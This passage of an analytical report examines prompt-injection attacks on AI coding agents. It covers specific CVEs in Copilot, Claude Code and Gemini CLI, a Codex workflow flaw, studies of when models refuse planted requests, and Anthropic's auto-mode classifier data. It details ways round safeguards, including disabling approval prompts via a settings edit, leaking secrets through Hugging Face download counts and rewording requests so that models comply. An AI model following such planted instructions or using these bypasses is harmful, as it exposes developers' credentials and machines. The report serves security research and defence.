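MITRE's entry does not explain what the user-written code did, so it doesn't show who is right. LangChain has a good case if the toolkit only passed the email to the model and a developer separately added an interpreter to run the model's replies. An email tool has to show the model emails, including those from strangers, and no change to the toolkit would remove the developer's interpreter.

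The same defence would be weak for the maths chain, because the call to exec was inside LangChain and a developer who wanted a calculator had not knowingly asked for a Python interpreter. It would also be weak for Vanna, where the dangerous feature was on by default. MS-Agent is harder to judge. Anyone who enables a tool called Shell should expect it to run commands, but a developer could reasonably have assumed that its built-in filter worked.

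The defence is therefore strongest where the developer knowingly enabled code execution and the library had promised no protection. Even then, it doesn't make the exposed applications any safer. Someone who upgrades LangChain after seeing a severity score of 9.8 may still be running the code that the supplier blames for the vulnerability.

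## What did the coding-agent CVEs require of the model?

The supplier of a coding agent cannot easily use LangChain's defence, because running commands is part of the product's purpose. But the supplier promises that the agent will ask before doing anything risky, or will stay within limits the developer has set. In most of the main CVEs of 2025 and 2026, that promise is broken when the model requests an action and the harness carries it out without the check the developer expected.

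These exploits required very different things of the model. To exploit a flaw in GitHub Copilot, an attacker needed the model to edit a settings file. One Claude Code flaw required the model to fetch pages from a well-known website. A Gemini CLI flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0 required nothing from the model.

### GitHub Copilot and its own approval setting

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the finder's account of CVE-2025-53773, reports that Copilot's agent mode in the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) could create and change files in the open project without asking. It wrote the changes straight to disk, whereas many other editors first show the developer a comparison to approve. One of the files it could change held a setting that turns off all requests for confirmation. The setting was experimental, but ordinary installations of VS Code included it.

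The attacker's text could be in a source file, a web page, a GitHub issue or the result of a tool call. In the demonstration, it was in a source file that the developer asked Copilot about. The text had to persuade the model to turn on the setting and then run a command in the terminal. The setting took effect immediately, so the developer saw no approval prompt for the command.

Turning on the setting would not have looked especially harmful. It is much like the colour-theme edit imagined earlier, and the researcher used the same route to turn the editor red. A model that knew what the setting did might have recognised that it removed a safeguard, but a developer can also want it on. The attacker chose the command, so how harmful it looked could vary. One demonstration only opened the calculator, while another downloaded malware that gave the researcher remote control of the computer.

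The researcher does report that the model often refused one variant, which hid the instructions in invisible characters so that a developer reading the file would not notice them. This variant worked several times but was unreliable. It requested the same actions, so the concealment itself may have triggered the refusals. The model may also have misread some of the hidden text, which would explain part of the unreliability but not the refusals.

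Copilot's approval check for commands worked as designed. The trouble was that a file edit, which needed no approval, could turn the check off.

The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Some weeks later, Microsoft said it was already tracking the problem, and it released a fix in its August security release. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record, scores the flaw 7.8 and lists Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12 as affected. The researcher's post is about VS Code, a different editor, so someone who checked only the record could wrongly conclude that VS Code was safe. Neither the record nor the post explains what Microsoft changed, but the existence of a fixed version of the editor suggests that Microsoft changed the harness and not the model.

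The researcher told Microsoft that the agent could also execute code through other files, by editing the one that defines a project's tasks or by adding a malicious server that provides outside tools. Developers often use several agents on one project, so one agent could also loosen another's rules. Protecting a single setting would leave these routes open, and the researcher preferred that a human approve every edit.

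### Claude Code's safe commands and its parser

Two Claude Code flaws that Anthropic disclosed in August and September 2025 let attackers bypass the approval prompt more directly. In both, the attacker's text could come from any untrusted content in the context window.

CVE-2025-55284 concerned Claude Code's list of commands deemed safe to run without asking the user. Anthropic explains in its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), that the list was too broad, so the model could read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation.

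Coding agents read files all the time, but they have much less reason to send a file's contents to an unfamiliar address, and an obvious reason to refuse if the file holds passwords. The model refused some forms of this request, so the attacker needed both the gap in the list and a wording that the model would accept.

Anthropic released the fix through automatic updates. OSV's entry lists 1.0.4 as the first fixed version, but Anthropic writes in the same entry that it forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update, a discrepancy that hardly matters now.

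CVE-2025-58764, the command-parsing error discussed earlier, was rated more severe than the flaw in the safe list, with a score of 8.7 compared with 7.1. OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025) rates it as a high risk to the integrity and availability of the developer's machine as well as to the confidentiality of its data. The safe-list flaw threatened only confidentiality.

Anthropic does not explain the parsing error. The advisory's title mentions rg, a program that searches files for text, which suggests that the harness treated a command as a harmless search when it would also run something else. A model has no reason to refuse a search, but it might refuse this command if it detected the other action. It could well be better at this than the harness, since models routinely write shell commands. But if the command starts another program by name, the model may not be able to tell from the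 command what that program does.

Once Anthropic had corrected the parser, such a command needed the developer's approval again.

### GitHub issues as a route to the model

In the attacks on Copilot and Claude Code described so far, a developer had to bring the attacker's text into a session, for example by opening a stranger's file. By 2026 many projects were also running coding agents in automated workflows, where a stranger could start the session.

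GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs a project's jobs on a temporary machine called a runner. A job can start when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). Some projects have an agent sort each new issue or review each pull request. On a public project, almost anyone can open an issue, and the text goes to the agent without a maintainer reading it first.

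The runner often holds credentials, such as API keys (secret strings that let a program use a service) and tokens that allow changes to the project. No one is at the runner to answer an approval prompt, so the operator has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take, and the harness has to enforce those decisions.

"Comment and Control", research published in April 2026, showed that the titles and comments of issues and pull requests could be used to hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, according to SecurityWeek. In Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed changes for security problems, a crafted pull request title got the agent to run commands, extract credentials and publish them as a security finding or in the job's log. In Google's Gemini CLI Action, a crafted title and comments exposed a full API key.

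The attacker's request to publish a live credential could look like part of the job, because a security reviewer is supposed to report exposed credentials. Otherwise, a model might be expected to refuse, since publishing one is clearly harmful. The agent's ordinary report was public, so the attacker needed no separate way to send data out of the runner.

### Three rounds with Claude Code

Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, took this kind of attack further by testing Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their own suppliers' repositories. He presented his findings at Black Hat in August 2026. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the suppliers could not blame a customer's mistake, because Meged used the default configurations.

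For Claude Code, the attacker's text was in a GitHub issue. What the model had to do changed as Anthropic patched each finding:

- At first the agent could run some shell commands, which had to pass 23 checks for command injection. The checks treated one option of the program Git as a harmless piece of text, but Git treated it as the location of a program to run. The model had to write a Git command with that option.
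- Anthropic then took away the agent's access to the shell. Meged got secrets out through commands for reading data that the harness approved automatically.
- After another patch, he got them out through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

CVE-2026-54316 covers only the Hugging Face finding. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages normally asks before visiting a new site. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the harness had approved Hugging Face in advance by hostname alone, so the approval covered every page on the site, including an attacker's pages. The approval also overrode the operator's list of allowed tools. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, so the model could encode a secret in its choice of requests, and the attacker could read it from the download counts.

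Programmers who work with AI routinely send requests to Hugging Face. Encoding a secret in a pattern of requests is unusual, though, and sorting a bug report doesn't require it. The harness had only a series of fetches from an approved site to go by. The model had more information, because the secret, the instructions and the fetches were all in its context window. Still, the attacker's text may well have given the encoding an innocent purpose.

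Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. OSV scores its severity at 6.0 under CVSS version 4, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* gives 9.1 under version 3.1. The press article *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) lists this CVE beside remote code execution, but that resulted from the Git finding. The CVE's record describes only data theft.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says each of Anthropic's patches closed the specific hole, but he could also tell from it where the boundary had moved and so where to look next. He does not think the patches were careless. Anthropic paid him a bounty for his findings across the rounds, and he thinks paying this way encourages a supplier to treat each bypass as separate and finished when the same underlying weakness keeps coming back.

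Some form of injection worked in all three rounds. Anthropic kept removing ways for the model to act, but the model could still be persuaded to use those that remained, a point Meged doesn't dwell on.

### Gemini CLI's two flaws

Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI on 24 April 2026 with a CVSS score of 10.0, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). It covers two flaws in headless mode, in which the agent runs without a person at the terminal. Only one of the flaws involves the model.

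CVE-2026-12537 could be exploited without involving the model. The attacker's text was in a configuration file that the harness read from the project folder, where it could arrive through a pull request, for example. In headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder and loaded the file. According to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a malicious file could run code on the host machine before the sandbox started. The exploit is therefore model-independent, like those for the Claude Code flaws that acted before the trust dialog.

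The other flaw was in YOLO mode, in which the agent acts without asking for confirmation. Operators could still write an allowlist of permitted commands, but Gemini CLI did not restrict the agent to those commands in this mode. If an operator allowed only echo, which prints text, the agent could still run any command. Google recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that sort issues submitted by strangers, but the allowlist gave operators who followed this advice no protection in YOLO mode.

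An attacker could exploit this with prompt injection. The model had to run a command outside the allowlist, and whether the command looked harmful depended on what the attacker wanted. Meged wanted credentials, and although Gemini CLI removed secrets from each command's environment, the command could read them from its parent process.

Researchers at Pillar Security, whom Google also credits in the advisory, targeted a different set of credentials. HackRead's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* describes how a standard step in the workflow had saved them in a configuration file. In the attempt the researchers demonstrated, the model read the file and sent them the credentials. These let the researchers start other jobs and eventually gain permission to change the code of Gemini CLI itself. An agent might have a good reason to read that file, but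 it has none to send the credentials to a stranger.

Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1. Headless mode now loads a folder's configuration only if the operator has marked the folder as trusted, and the allowlist applies in YOLO mode too. Google warned that some existing workflows would stop working until their operators reviewed them. Meged prefers this to Anthropic's series of patches because Google treated the problem as one of trust rather than a single bug.

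The April advisory's 10.0 applies to the two flaws together. When CVE-2026-12537 appeared in June, Google scored the configuration-file flaw alone at 10.0 under CVSS version 4, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) also lists 7.8 under version 3. The record does not mention the allowlist, so a reader who looks up this CVE after hearing of a 10.0 prompt injection in Gemini CLI will find a flaw that needs no prompt injection.

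### Codex and the instructions it left for itself

OpenAI's Codex had a similar problem in a workflow that checked whether a new GitHub issue repeated an old one. The workflow ran the agent twice in the same workspace, with more privileges the second time. The attacker's text, placed in an issue, had to persuade the model to write a file called AGENTS.md during the first run. Codex reads this file for a project's standing instructions, much as Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, so the second run loaded the attacker's instructions as trusted.

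Writing a short text file looks harmless, and projects often ask agents to maintain their instruction files. Following AGENTS.md looks even more harmless, because that is what the file is for. In the second run, the model could still have refused if the instructions were alarming, but it could no longer see that they came from a stranger's issue, which would have been a useful clue.

Codex's sandbox protects certain paths, but it did not stop one stage of a workflow from leaving a file that the next stage would trust. Witts reports that OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as a source of untrusted input. Underhill lists a CVE for Anthropic's product and none for OpenAI's.

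A change to OpenAI's own workflow does not fix similar workflows that others built. Their operators have no new product version to install, so each has to separate the stages themselves, and without a CVE many will not hear that they should. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found configurations similar to the ones it had attacked in more than 100 public repositories, a count that covers all three suppliers' agents.

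### How much was there to refuse?

Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" in his attacks and that the actual vulnerabilities were in the harness. The fixes support his claim, since the vendors changed a parser, a list of safe commands, an approved hostname, the handling of trusted folders and the layout of a workflow. None announced training a model to refuse the attacker's request.

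This evidence is weaker than it looks. A CVE record lists affected versions of a product, so flaws that a new version can fix are the most likely to get one. A supplier that responded to an attack by training its model might have nothing to put in the catalogue, and these suppliers may have done such training without disclosing it. The Codex case strengthens the evidence a little, because OpenAI changed the workflow even though there was no CVE to resolve.

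The word "just" also understates the model's part. Each of these exploits except CVE-2026-12537 fails if the model doesn't follow the attacker's instructions. An agent that always ignored instructions in GitHub issues would not have leaked any secrets in Meged's three rounds, even with every harness flaw unfixed. No supplier can promise such an agent, so the harness flaws still needed fixing.

Some of the attacks gave the model little to refuse because they asked only for ordinary actions. Copilot's settings edit and the file that Codex wrote were of this kind, and the search command in Claude Code probably was too. The attacks in which a model handed over credentials asked for more than ordinary actions, so the model had more reason to refuse. CVE-2025-55284 and CVE-2026-54316 fall in between, because they used a series of ordinary steps that added up to theft.

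Distinguishing between a single tool call and the whole task fits the cases better. Most of the calls that got past a harness were ordinary on their own, which is partly why the harness allowed them. The harm came from the combination, which a model can sometimes detect when a harness cannot. The reports don't show how often models detected it and refused, because researchers publish the attempts that work.

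In the table, the Gemini CLI allowlist flaw has its own row because it differs so much from the CVE in the same advisory.

| Flaw | Attacker's text | What the model had to do | Did it look harmful? | What failed in the harness | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Source file, web page, issue or tool result | Edit a setting, then run a command | The edit, hardly; the command, depending on the attacker | Unapproved edits could turn off approvals | August 2025 release |
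| Claude Code, CVE-2025-55284 | Any untrusted content | Read a file and send it out | Sending it, yes | Safe-command list was too broad | Automatic update in 2025 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-58764 | Any untrusted content | Write a command that the harness misread | Probably not, if it resembled a search | Command parser | Version 1.0.105 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316 | GitHub issue or other untrusted content | Encode a secret in web requests | Each request, no; the whole task, yes | Approval covered an entire website | Version 2.1.163 |
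| Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 | Configuration file | Nothing | Not applicable | Automatic trust in the folder | Version 0.39.1 |
| Gemini CLI, allowlist flaw | GitHub issue | Run a command outside the allowlist | Depending on the attacker; stealing keys, yes | YOLO mode ignored the allowlist's details | Version 0.39.1 |
| Codex workflow, no CVE | GitHub issue | Write an instruction file, then follow it | Writing it, no | Two stages shared a workspace | Separate jobs |

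## Why does a model refuse one request and carry out another with the same effect?

In several of these attacks, each action the attacker needed from the model looked ordinary. For example, a stranger might plant two requests in a project's documentation. The first asks a coding agent to copy the developer's passwords to the stranger's computer. The second asks it to run the project's set-up script before starting work, and the script copies the passwords to the same computer.

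Both requests have the same effect, but a well-trained model would probably refuse the first because its wording describes a theft. The second reads like routine maintenance that many legitimate projects require, and it doesn't mention passwords.

The model could read the script before running it and still not know whether it is harmful. The script might download the rest of its code from a website, or send files to an address that could plausibly belong to the company's backup service. Whether the copying is theft then depends on who controls that address, which the model may not be able to tell from its context window.

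So the model has to work out who is asking and what the action will do, and it has to infer both from text.

### Who is asking?

When VS Code sends a conversation to a model, it labels each message as coming from the system, the user or a tool. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which GitHub Security Lab (2025) announced on 25 August, explains that the servers behind Copilot then combine all the messages into a single text prompt. A programmer can mark part of a database request as data, and the database will not execute it. A language model has no equivalent setting, so training can only make it more likely to treat a tool's output as data.

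Sometimes the harness obscures where text came from. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how Copilot Chat added a file's name to the user's prompt, so that Claude Sonnet 4 could follow an instruction in the name. The attack didn't work every time, which Tenable suggests was due to the model's randomness or some other protection. A model that gave the user's message strict priority might have been no safer, because the attacker's text was in that message.

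Michael Stepankin, the GitHub researcher behind the August post, planted instructions in GitHub issues and asked Copilot about them. He found that tool output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 into doing something quite different from what the user had asked. The models often didn't comply at first, so he had to borrow jailbreaking techniques. Some of these made the planted text refer to or resemble other parts of the prompt. The models then tended to treat it as part of Copilot's own instructions, even though it was labelled as tool output.

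Of three models from 2025, Stepankin thought Claude Sonnet 4 was the most thoroughly trained to resist, "but even it can be reliably tricked". This is an expert's impression, as he reports no success rates. Copilot also ran its models at a temperature of 0, which makes replies to the same prompt more consistent. That suits programmers, but GitHub points out that it also makes a successful injection easier to repeat.

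### What will the action do?

Researchers can test how much a refusal depends on wording by making similar requests in different words. Saha, Chen and colleagues tested seven models this way in *Breaking the Code* (2025), including GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The attacker typed the requests directly, without prompt injection, so only a refusal could stop the attack. Each model ran inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and started with an empty folder.

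Explicit prompts named the kind of attack program to write, while implicit prompts described what the program should do and left out the telltale words. GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 15% of the explicit prompts and 49% of the implicit ones. For o1, the figures were 19% and 65%. Llama 3 8B, which refused few explicit prompts, went only from 73% to 84%. In OpenAI's Codex with a newer model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini, the rate rose from 16% to 37%. The percentages imply that there were 80 explicit prompts and 102 implicit ones, so the two sets were not exact pairs, and some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

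In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed. They built a small to-do application and asked coding agents to repair a failing test. The attacker controlled the application's backend service and planted text in its error messages. The credentials were fake, and the agents could run commands without human approval.

Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly resisted three of the ten actions the researchers tried to get them to perform. The original requests for these three actions contained explicit commands, file paths or permission changes. The researchers then reworded the requests in the language of diagnosis and repair, but kept the action and the test for success the same. The table gives the number of successes in 15 trials.

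| Action | Codex, original | Codex, reworded | Claude Code, original | Claude Code, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect local account details | 2 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Change a file's permissions | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Add a key that lets the attacker log in | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

Fifteen trials is a small number, but the rise occurs in every row for both products.

Before any rewording, Claude Code sent a private login key to the attacker in 9 of 15 trials, and Codex did so in 14. Neither ever changed the file's permissions, which is arguably the milder request, so refusals don't seem to have followed the seriousness of the harm. It seems that certain words and operations triggered resistance and the request to send the key contained fewer of them. Fu and colleagues tested whole products, so they can't say how much of this came from the models and how much from the software around them.

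A web address can have the same effect as a suspicious word. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (March 2026), Huang, Huang and Milani Fard compared seven development tools they had tested in November 2025. They put the attacker's text in the description of an add-on tool, which the harness gives to the model to explain how to use the add-on. They tried to get each product to read sensitive files, log the user's activity, display a deceptive link, and download and run a remote script.

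Cursor and Cline (a coding agent that works inside VS Code) both rejected the script when its address looked obviously malicious and ran it otherwise. An attacker can just as easily register an innocent-looking address. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI never ran the script, which the researchers attribute to refusals by the models. The first three used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cline was tested with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and grok-code-fast-1, and the results don't show which of them ran the script.

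The file-reading test gives a cleaner comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read the files in Claude Desktop and Continue, but Claude Code was only partly protected when using the same model. Huang and colleagues rated each outcome as safe, partial or unsafe but gave no success rates, so one lucky or unlucky attempt could explain this difference.

The wording of some harmful requests barely reveals the attack. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (October 2026) tested whether planted text could get an agent to use a software package whose name differs slightly from that of a well-known one. Programmers add packages all the time, and the danger depends on who published this one. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant agent in the study, but the attack still worked in 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on the task set.

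### Where does the text arrive?

Fu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the planted text identical and changing only its location. The text appeared in a project document, in a log about the failure, or in an error message that the backend service returned when the agent called it. The developer's task included looking in the relevant place, so the agent read the text every time. Each percentage below covers 45 trials, spread over three actions.

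| Model | Project document | Log | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.9% | 35.6% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2% | 57.8% | 97.8% |

One of the three actions was stealing an API key. Neither model stole the key when the request was in a document, but both did in 14 of 15 trials when the request was in an error message.

A likely reason is that debugging mostly means reading error messages and acting on them. If a service reports that a setting is missing, a useful agent adds the setting. The agent also has good reason to trust a service about its own faults, but that trust shouldn't extend to requests for the developer's passwords. To resist the attack, a model has to notice where a legitimate report turns into an illegitimate demand. A request for an API key in a document has no such connection to the agent's task, so it stands out more.

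These figures come from mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness. Fu and colleagues found that success rates were lower in commercial products. Across all ten actions, the rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% when GPT-5.4-mini ran in Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code.

The developer's own request also matters, at least in some tests. *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026) placed attacks in repositories and gave agents running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 different jobs to do there. In every combination of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often, and the developer got the fewest warnings, when the agent was asked to run the project's tests. Running tests already involves executing the project's commands, so one more command is probably less conspicuous than it would be during a document edit. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again the most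 resistant.

An earlier and much smaller test suggested that the developer's request hardly mattered. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu and colleagues tried 20 planted actions in the editor Cursor with five versions of the developer's request, and between 15 and 19 actions succeeded with each version. The text around the planted instruction did matter. The standard text, which presented the action as a necessary part of the job, succeeded 15 times out of 20. When the researchers removed most of that framing but kept the action unchanged, one version of the text succeeded once and another never did.

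### The same model in two editors

The main experiment in *Your AI, My Shell* dates from May 2025 and remains one of the largest of its kind. Liu and colleagues wrote 314 instructions, each for a different harmful action, and planted them in coding rule files, sets of standing instructions that programmers share online. They switched on automatic approval of commands and asked Cursor and GitHub Copilot to tidy up a project according to those rules, running each test once.

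The researchers had first removed openly hostile wording from the descriptions, partly to avoid triggering the models' safety training. The success rates therefore apply to disguised requests, and an attacker who used openly hostile wording would presumably succeed less often.

With Cursor choosing the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the instructions succeeded, depending on the project. The researchers compared editors and models on one TypeScript project:

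| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen automatically by Cursor | 83.4% | Not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% | 41.1% |

(Liu and colleagues give two different figures for Gemini in Cursor.)

Claude resisted somewhat better than Gemini in Cursor, but worse in Copilot. Gemini's own results differed by more than 30 percentage points between the two editors, although the model is nominally the same, and that gap is too large to be chance with 314 instructions. Each editor gives the model its own instructions and tools and presents the rule file in its own way. These differences are the obvious possible causes, but the study didn't isolate the cause.

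Success also varied with the kind of action. In Cursor's automatic setting, an average of 91.1% of attempts to gather information about the computer succeeded across five projects, compared with 68.2% of attempts to get credentials and 55.6% of attempts to send data out. We would expect roughly this order if models respond to signs of harm, since programmers constantly list files and check settings but rarely upload them to unknown recipients. However, the 55.6% figure is based on only nine actions.

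The failed attacks were not necessarily refusals, because the researchers recorded the commands that ran but not the conversations. In 44.9% of the tests of Copilot with Gemini, the agent ran only ordinary development commands. It may have declined the planted request, or it may never have taken it as an instruction. For Copilot with Claude, the largest group of failures, 26.8% of all tests, involved no commands at all, and the reason is just as unclear. The evidence for the successes is stronger, because the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action.

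They also asked the editor to put the harmful commands in a program file instead of straight into the terminal, and in 277 of 314 tests it wrote a program that contained them. A developer who later ran that program during normal work would run the commands too, without the agent requesting anything at that moment that looked like an attack.

### Refusals reversed in later steps

When a chatbot refuses, its turn usually ends, and nothing more happens unless the user tries again. In an agent, the harness may start another step by itself.

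Saha and colleagues compared the same seven models with and without an agent around them, using only the explicit prompts. Six of the seven produced harmful code more often inside the agent, and the rate across all seven rose by an average factor of 1.6. Qwen3-235B's rate rose from 11% to 26%, and Llama 3 8B's from 35% to 73%.

Judging by the logs, the model would refuse at first, and the harness would then send a scripted prompt to continue. While planning its next step, the model would recast the request as an educational demonstration and write a harmless-looking fragment. Over the following steps, it would fill in the fragment until the program was complete. The refusal was still in the context window as one passage among many, but the harness had not recorded it as a decision that closed the task.

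GPT-4.1 was the exception, falling from 34% to 15%. Its agent often asked for clarification, and nobody replied because the experiment was fully automatic. This gave some protection, which would disappear as soon as a person answered.

A model's refusals don't always weaken as a conversation continues. In the tests of the TicketOracle website described above, Claude Opus 4.6 refused more briefly and firmly over time. The difference may come from the models or from the pressure on them, since Saha and colleagues' harness repeatedly prompted for progress on the task, but there isn't enough evidence to say which.

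Existing code had an even larger effect than the loop. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of requests when it started from an empty folder, and with 98% when the folder held a malicious program with a piece missing. Filling in a missing function is much like ordinary programming. Most of the completed single-file programs didn't run, often because the agent failed to edit the file correctly, so the compliance rate overstates the practical danger in that setting. In projects with several files, however, the models produced harmful code that ran in 31% of cases on average.

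All but one of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Later models may stick to a refusal more consistently, and a harness could also stop when the model refuses.

### Can training teach a model whose instructions to follow?

The most hopeful reply is that a model doesn't have to recognise harm if it can recognise where an instruction came from. Developers can train models to give instructions from the vendor and the user priority over anything in a web page or a tool's output. A model that had learned this perfectly would behave like the strict model imagined earlier. It would ignore both requests at the start of this section, the theft and the set-up script, because a stranger made them, regardless of what the script contained.

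Recent results give this view some support. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Nakibly and Babo collected 43 attacks that people had hidden in real GitHub issues and pull requests, and replayed them against five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Four models never complied, and the fifth, a small and fast one, carried out 19% of the attacks. Fifteen months earlier, Stepankin could use text in a GitHub issue to mislead every model he named.

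Some of that contrast comes from the attacks. Stepankin adjusted his wording until it worked, whereas Nakibly and Babo replayed text that attackers had already written. They took one response from each model, using simulated tools, so the models never reached the later steps, where they sometimes stop refusing. Even for attacks of this quality, zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The result also doesn't show whether a model ignored the text because of where it came from or refused because the text looked harmful. Only the first would support the idea that models have learned to take the source of text into account.

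The evidence on the other side also has gaps. Fu and colleagues used carefully constructed attacks, but on models older or smaller than Claude Opus 5.5. The newest models may well resist many of the error messages in those attacks. They might also resist the crude attacks found on GitHub but still fall for a well-made one. Testing the newest models with Fu and colleagues' method would be more informative than either study.

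Even a model trained well to rank instructions by source can be misled, because the text's apparent source can be wrong or missing by the time the model sees it. The package attack described above used CLAUDE.md, a file the model is supposed to follow. In the Codex workflow, text from a stranger's issue reached the second run as the project's own AGENTS.md.

An agent also cannot ignore everything that outsiders write. A developer who asks it to fix a failing test wants it to act on the error message. The model therefore has to distinguish useful advice from attempts to take control of the agent, and if it is too cautious it stops being useful. Fu and colleagues measured this by adding instructions to the agent's prompt and pairing each attack with a legitimate request for something similar.

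When agents were given a general warning that tool output might be unsafe, attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy against whole classes of action cut this to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of the legitimate requests. Saha and colleagues tried a milder instruction that told the model to check the request and the folder for possible harm before starting. It lowered compliance by 19 to 43 percentage points in four of five models and made almost no difference to Qwen3. They didn't report how this affected ordinary work.

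These were changes to a prompt, and training might produce a better balance. It could also teach a model to open an unfamiliar script before running it, or to ask the developer whether an address belongs to the company. This would make the agent slower and interrupt the developer more often, and the developer may not know the answer either.

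## How often do refusals hold, in tests and in real attacks?

Many of the experiments described so far used models that have since been replaced. The strongest evidence for relying on a model's judgement is more recent and comes from Anthropic. On 14 August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the tests behind that decision.

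In auto mode, an attack can fail because the model ignores or refuses it, or because the classifier blocks the resulting action. Anthropic's argument relies on both, and some of its tests provide much more evidence about one than the other.

### What auto mode checks

Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic says a fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. The developer's own allow rules let through other actions. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules that it recognises as broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because those would let commands skip the classifier.

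Among the remaining actions, the classifier mainly looks for those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment. After a block, the model usually tries a safer route or asks the developer. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

A separate detector scans web pages, files and tool output before the model reads them. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the model, the detector adds a warning to the context window, but the outcome still depends on how the model responds.

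### People compared with the classifier

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be judged against how developers handle approval prompts in practice. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the 97% rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. A better test is whether they notice dangerous commands.

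Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Anthropic also says that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. That leaves 110 commands that both allowed.

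| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A developer who used both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also became less likely to catch dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

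The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at stake. That may have made them careless, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A bigger limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous. An attacker would try to make a command look like part of the task, and the study doesn't show how well people or the classifier would catch such a command. Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the commands. He also distinguished accidents, where an agent deletes the wrong thing by itself, from prompt injection, which worries him more. The study mainly tests whether a reviewer catches an obviously bad command, whatever caused it.

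### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The threshold for serious harm was damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

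These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't mean that 6.3% of manually approved sessions end in serious harm. The comparison also depends on the safety systems flagging sessions the same way in both modes. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, two of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 32 manual sessions and 83 auto-mode sessions, including the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. The bias could equally run the other way and make auto mode look worse than it is.

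Developers also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic found the same gap at every severity level, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't remove either problem. I put less weight on this result than on the controlled study, where auto mode and the testers at least judged the same commands.

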